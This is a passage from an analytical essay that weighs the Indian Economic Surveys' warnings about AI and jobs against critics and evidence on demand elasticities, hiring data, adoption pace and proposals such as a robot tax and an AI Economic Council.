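Barua does not discuss service exporters, for whom a robot tax would be riskiest. As with the AI Economic Council, the difficulty is that foreign clients could go elsewhere or automate the work themselves. A tax that raised Indian suppliers' costs might therefore make the jobs disappear sooner. The government could exempt exports, as it does under its goods and services tax, but the robot tax would then miss much of the IT work that worried Nageswaran's office. It would be more workable for banks and retailers whose customers are in India.

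Government policy has been moving the other way. *Job Crisis or Sustainable Growth*, a general critique of AI policy in The Wire, points out that the 2026-27 budget gave foreign data companies that use Indian data centres a 20-year tax holiday. Supporters of a robot tax could start by asking the government to end it. In November 2026 NASSCOM asked for a three-year government scheme to support IT firms through the change to AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Nasscom seeks AI transformation scheme for IT firms in Budget 2027-28* (2026). In October the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) reported that Nageswaran's list of five AI risks included data-centre debt and the public finances as well as jobs.

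### Too cheerful about today's jobs

In The Wire, Ubaid Mushtaq and Aurolipsa Das, who teach economics at SRM University in Andhra Pradesh, listed ten errors in the 2026 Survey. They do not discuss AI, but their criticism matters to the AI chapter because Nageswaran's office wants AI introduced no faster than the economy can absorb the people it displaces.

Mushtaq and Das describe India as "work-poor" rather than jobless. They point out that the country's labour surveys count anyone who worked for one hour in the past week as employed, including unpaid helpers in a family business. Rising employment can therefore mean that more people are sharing the same work. They also object to treating new provident fund accounts as new jobs, since many belong to people who changed employers or whose existing jobs became formal.

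If a call-centre worker lost her job to AI and then helped in her brother's shop for a few hours a week, the official unemployment rate would not rise. If the AI Economic Council relied on that rate to decide whether to slow AI down, it would see no reason to act. It would also need figures on hours and earnings.

Their critique also weakens the 2025 chapter's call for companies to show "a high degree of social responsibility". Where good jobs are scarce, workers have little power to resist replacement. Mushtaq and Das add that the government's manufacturing incentives reward scale and output, leaving employment as a by-product. Companies have little reason to put jobs first when the state does not require it even of the firms it subsidises.

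The journalist Mitali Mukherjee was harsher about the July 2024 Survey, which preceded both AI chapters. In its chapter *Employment and Skill Development*, Nageswaran's office reported that labour indicators had improved over six years and unemployment had fallen to 3.2 per cent. The Survey also described AI as casting a "huge pall of uncertainty" over workers. In The Wire's *No Jobs Problem and No Household Distress*, Mukherjee accused the Survey of using AI to absolve a government that had been in power for a decade, and Nageswaran of "making a cruel joke".

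She complains that he worried too much about AI and too little about the existing shortage of jobs. This does not fit the 2025 chapter well, because his office based that warning on the existing shortage and asked the state to act. But the danger she saw is real, since any government could blame AI for unemployment that began long before it.

### Unions and the opposition

No trade union, opposition party or labour economist appears to have replied directly to either AI chapter. *防堵AI引爆科技業裁員潮 印度勞工團體促立專法保障* (林, 2026), a Chinese-language report, describes related demands made by the IT workers' union NITES in November 2026, but mentions neither Nageswaran nor the Survey. NITES wants the government to make companies disclose layoffs caused by AI, give notice, pay fair severance and retrain staff effectively. Its president, Harpreet Singh Saluja, said that handing out online course materials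 was not real help.

Disclosure would give the AI Economic Council some of the figures it needs, although companies could still blame other causes. NITES also wants the government to hold talks with NASSCOM, IT companies and workers' representatives. The compact proposed in the 2025 Survey includes government, business and universities, but not workers. That is a serious omission from a plan meant to protect them, and the union's version is better.

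Rahul Gandhi, the leader of the opposition, told the lower house of Parliament on 11 February 2026 that AI would replace many software engineers and that companies like Infosys would struggle. In the same speech he agreed "100 per cent" with the Economic Survey, according to the Indian National Congress' *Rahul Gandhi thrashes govt. over wholesale surrender before US over trade deal* (2026). He was referring to the Survey's description of an unstable world, not its AI chapter. The Week's *Fireworks in Lok Sabha as Rahul Gandhi lashes out at govt* (2026) also links his use of the Survey to geopolitics. Gandhi wanted India to bargain harder over its data with the United States, but the party's account of the speech includes no proposal for the engineers.

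ThePrint's *‘Blind’ Budget* reported that his party colleague P. Chidambaram had accused the government of ignoring its own Survey when it wrote the budget. His complaint was about jobs and growth in general, not AI.

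## Where the two sides disagree, and the evidence

Nageswaran and his critics agree that India needs more productive jobs and better-trained workers. They disagree over whether AI will add service jobs or cut them, whether India has time to prepare, and whether its government can control how fast AI spreads. These are partly factual questions, and some evidence has begun to appear.

### Will AI add service jobs or cut them?

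The argument from history relies on customers buying enough extra to create jobs when AI makes a service cheaper. This depends on the demand elasticity, the percentage by which demand for a service rises when its price falls by one per cent. If the elasticity is above 1 and firms pass on their savings, sales grow faster than productivity and employment rises, but if it is below 1, employment falls.

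Nageswaran's office estimated this figure for several industries in the 2025 Economic Survey, using Reserve Bank of India data from 1994 to 2023. It borrowed the method from James Bessen, who found that automation in American textiles, steel and car-making brought almost four decades of job growth before employment levelled off.

Suppose AI makes every worker 10 per cent more productive and firms cut their prices by about 9 per cent to match. The elasticities in the table come from the Survey, and the other two columns are calculated from them.

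| Sector | Demand elasticity | Change in sales | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 1.86 | +19.4% | +8.5% |
| Health and social work | 1.30 | +13.2% | +2.9% |
| Retail and wholesale trade | 1.20 | +12.1% | +1.9% |
| Business services | 1.08 | +10.8% | +0.8% |
| Education | 0.77 | +7.6% | −2.2% |
| Post and telecom | 0.32 | +3.1% | −6.3% |

In finance, customers would buy 19.4 per cent more, but existing staff could supply only 10 per cent more, so employers would need 8.5 per cent more people. Post and telecom firms would sell only 3.1 per cent more and could do so with fewer people.

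Business services include IT, so that row matters most to the argument but is also the least certain. An elasticity of 1.08 is so close to 1 that a small error would turn the gain into a loss, and the Survey gives no margin of error. Nageswaran's office warned that the categories were broad. Call centres and back offices might shrink while the offices that foreign companies run in India for more skilled work kept growing. The data also stop in 2023, so they mostly record how customers responded to earlier technology.

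The arithmetic assumes that firms pass on all their savings to customers. If they passed on only half, employment in business services would fall by about 4 per cent, and even finance would lose a little. The office made a similar point about telecoms, where a few large companies may keep the savings as profit. The prices Indian firms charge their clients, and whether clients order more work when those prices drop, should therefore help show whether AI will create IT jobs.

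For the 2026 Economic Survey, the office looked for early signs of AI's effect on jobs in the United States, where white-collar firms are further ahead in using AI. It modelled the number of non-supervisory workers in professional, business and information services between March 2016 and July 2025. The model accounted for wages, interest rates, consumer prices and GDP, and it allowed the link between GDP and employment to change after December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT came out.

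Economic growth brought fewer extra jobs in these services than it had before. The long-run coefficient for the change was -0.938, with a standard error of 0.154, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The equivalent coefficient for the rest of the private sector was close to zero.

This is the strongest sign in either chapter that growth might stop creating office jobs, but it is hard to interpret. The office left out the coefficient for the earlier period "for brevity", so readers can't tell whether employment's response to growth halved or disappeared. The regression also shows an upward shift in employment after 2022, which the office thought might come from firms hiring people to integrate AI. The size of the coefficients suggests that the office measured GDP as the logarithm of billions of dollars. If so, the upward shift and the weaker response to growth roughly cancel out at the level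 of American output in those years. The regression therefore doesn't show that these industries employ fewer people than they otherwise would.

It also does not show that AI was responsible, a point the office itself stressed. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back from late 2022. Comparing them with the rest of the economy rules out causes that affected all companies, such as a general slowdown, but not a cause specific to technology companies.

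The office was less careful with *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, which it cited as evidence that exposure to AI made little difference to job prospects. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, gives the figure the Survey left out, a 16 per cent fall in young workers' employment relative to others. Employment among older workers had not changed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* also found that the losses were concentrated in occupations where AI automates tasks rather than helps people do them.

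The Survey's summary could still hold for the workforce as a whole, because people under 26 are a small part of it. But India's most pressing problem is finding first jobs for young people, and the office left out the half of the paper relevant to that problem. Tawil adds that other researchers dispute whether AI has affected employment at all.

### What the Indian and Asian figures add

The best Indian evidence so far is more encouraging. In *India's Jobs in Transition*, an Ashoka University report, Ahmed, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) matched the government's labour force survey with two measures of how much of each occupation's work AI can do. Between 2018-19 and 2025, India added 2.4 million waged jobs for software, database and network professionals, and 2.7 million for business, finance and sales professionals. Even the number of keyboard operators, including typists and data-entry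 clerks, grew by 740,000.

The growth was uneven. The least exposed fifth of occupations increased their share of workers by 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points, depending on the measure, and the most exposed fifth by 0.6 points. Moderately exposed occupations barely grew. Median real wages rose by 22.6 per cent for professionals but fell by about 20 per cent for technicians and associate professionals, which Ahmed and colleagues think may partly reflect AI. Mining and construction labour added the most jobs, 14.8 million. A graduate who lost an office job would find plenty of work that AI can't do, but most of it is badly paid, and pay in low-skill occupations rose by only 8 to 12 per cent in seven years.

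These figures rule out a collapse in exposed jobs by 2025, but not a slowdown after ChatGPT's release. The comparison starts four years before that release, so a hiring boom in 2021 would hide a weak 2024. The figures also don't show whether the new software jobs went to beginners. The labour force survey is conducted every year, so researchers could compare people in their twenties before and after 2022, though they would have to allow for changes to the survey's sampling in 2025.

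NASSCOM, the IT industry's trade body, reported a growing workforce, but that is a poor test of a warning about beginners. The ICRIER study found that hiring of beginners had slowed. A better test would be the number of graduates each large IT firm hires every year.

The IMF looked at hiring more directly in its October 2026 outlook for Asia and the Pacific, using about 40 million online job advertisements from 19 economies. According to webindia123's *AI reshapes labour demand across Asia* (2026), employers' demand fell by nearly 10 per cent in occupations more exposed to AI, relative to those less exposed, after ChatGPT's launch. The decline then levelled off. China Daily's *Asia-Pacific urged to ready workers for AI* (2026) reported that Krishna Srinivasan, director of the IMF's Asia and Pacific department, took this to mean that AI was "reshaping work more than eliminating it".

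The fall supports Nageswaran, while the levelling off supports the optimists, particularly as AI kept improving in the meantime. The IMF also found that firms adopting AI increased their demand for labour faster than other firms, even in exposed occupations. But firms that are already growing may be the ones that can afford to adopt AI, which weakens this evidence. The 10 per cent figure is a regional average, so India's could be quite different.

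Georgieva (2026), in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, cited the same decline but wrote that "so far, there is no apparent impact on the job market". Both can be true, because job advertisements measure hiring, not total employment. In another IMF study, *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future*, Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues (2026) linked the spread of AI skills to lower employment in occupations that are highly exposed to AI and get little help from it, and considered this a problem for young people.

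On present evidence, the critics are right that AI has not reduced the number of service jobs in India, and Nageswaran is right to worry about entry-level workers. Hiring figures by age and occupation would show whether the hiring slowdown is temporary. His warning would look too strong if graduate recruitment recovered while companies used more AI, but the argument from history would look doubtful if recruitment stayed low while revenue grew.

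### Does India have time?

The 2025 chapter's plan for new institutions depended on AI spreading slowly. Nageswaran's office wrote that the field was "still far from having a model come up with original, publishable research", which it took as a sign of how immature the technology was.

That judgement lasted 16 months, until an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture in May 2026 that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026) that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

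AI's effects on business have come more slowly than its advances in mathematics. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37 per cent. Use is much more common. The 2026 Economic Survey cites McKinsey's previous survey, in which 88 per cent of organisations used AI in at least one part of the business, but only 7 per cent of those had fully deployed it.

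Tawil describes two tests that suggest why. In one, expert judges rated work by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on well-defined professional tasks as equal to or better than a human's 83 per cent of the time. In the other, which used freelance projects that would take a person several days, the best system tested by March 2026 reached a human standard in about 4 per cent of cases. Companies have released stronger models since, so the second figure is probably out of date. But to replace an employee, a firm needs AI that can handle the whole job, including its unwritten duties.

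The 2025 chapter relied on Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, when it claimed that AI was not yet dependable enough to sell as a finished product. According to Tawil, the two researchers later found that almost two years of rapid progress in capability had brought only modest gains in reliability. So the office underestimated how quickly AI would improve, but its forecast of slow adoption has held up fairly well.

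Workers may have less time than companies do, because graduates are affected as soon as employers change their hiring plans. A manager who expects AI to write routine code next year may stop recruiting junior programmers this year, long before the company's profits show any benefit. The office wrote in 2025 that labour markets were already shifting "in anticipation of a distant future", but it didn't connect this to its claim that India had time.

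Another of the office's reasons for confidence has held up less well. It wrote that AI was so new that rich and poor countries were on an equal footing in finding uses for it. A year later, it described a world in which a few firms control the most advanced models and most countries are only users. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, found a similar divide in data on how people use Anthropic's models. In developing economies, virtually all the value came from a small group of professionals. On the paper's index of how concentrated the value was, these economies scored close to 1, while rich countries averaged 0.4 to 0.5.

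Most Indian workers have more time before AI affects their jobs, because it is still little used on the farms and building sites and in the small shops where they work. That is little comfort to the IT and office workers Nageswaran's office was most concerned about, because they belong to the group already using AI.

A timetable would make the claim testable. If a retraining scheme needed four years to reach a million workers, but employers stopped hiring for those workers' jobs after two, India would not have had enough time, however long AI took to reach everyone else. Nearly two years after saying the time was available, the office has published neither figure.

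### Can India set the pace?

The AI Economic Council would have no say over the foreign clients who buy much of India's IT work. The government has least influence over exported business services, where the elasticity estimated by Nageswaran's office is close to break-even for jobs, and most over services that Indians buy from each other, such as banking, health care and retail, where the office's estimates imply that AI would add jobs. If these estimates are roughly right, a council that slowed AI wherever it could would mostly slow it in services where it would add jobs. Telecoms are the clearest exception, since their customers are mostly in India and the office expects automation there to displace workers.

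Delaying AI would also mean forgoing economic growth. Tom Orlik, chief economist of Bloomberg Economics, estimates that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to India's growth, according to Business Standard's *AI gains may translate into income growth in 5 years for India* (2026). If India could achieve the full gain but delayed it by two years, its economy would end up about 1.8 per cent smaller than it might have been, a large loss for a country that needs growth to create jobs.

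But 0.9 points is the top of Orlik's range, and it applies only if AI mainly makes people more productive in jobs they keep. If AI replaces workers, he said, productivity may still rise, but the gains would go mostly to business owners and early investors. He does not know which will happen and thinks it will depend partly on what companies and governments choose to do. The estimate is therefore a reason not to delay tools that assist workers, but it is little help in judging what would be lost by delaying tools that replace them, which are the ones Nageswaran wants to slow down. Telling the two kinds of tools apart is difficult, as it was for a robot tax.

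Orlik also expects the gains to take three to five years, because companies have to build AI into their systems and routines. He thinks Indian IT firms are well placed to do that work. If he is right, foreign clients' adoption of AI could bring Indian suppliers new contracts even as it ends old ones. The suppliers would need experience with AI to win the new contracts, and holding back its use in India would make that harder.

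IMF economists are also wary of falling behind. In *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026) built a model in which well-prepared rich economies adopt AI early and immediately grow faster. Poorer ones lag, and the gap is temporary in principle but may last a long time. This is only a model result, and the countries in it fall behind because they are unprepared, not because a council told firms to wait. It supports the spending on skills that Nageswaran wants at least as much as it counts against his caution.

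India could test whether pacing AI adoption works before giving anyone the power to enforce it. The government could introduce an AI tool in some branches of a state-owned bank, delay it in similar branches, and compare jobs, pay and service after two years. If the branches that waited kept more staff and served customers just as well, Nageswaran would have a case for applying the policy more widely. The trial would not measure the effect on exports. To judge that, he would need to know how much work foreign clients move elsewhere when an Indian supplier adopts AI more slowly than its competitors, and neither Survey includes an estimate.
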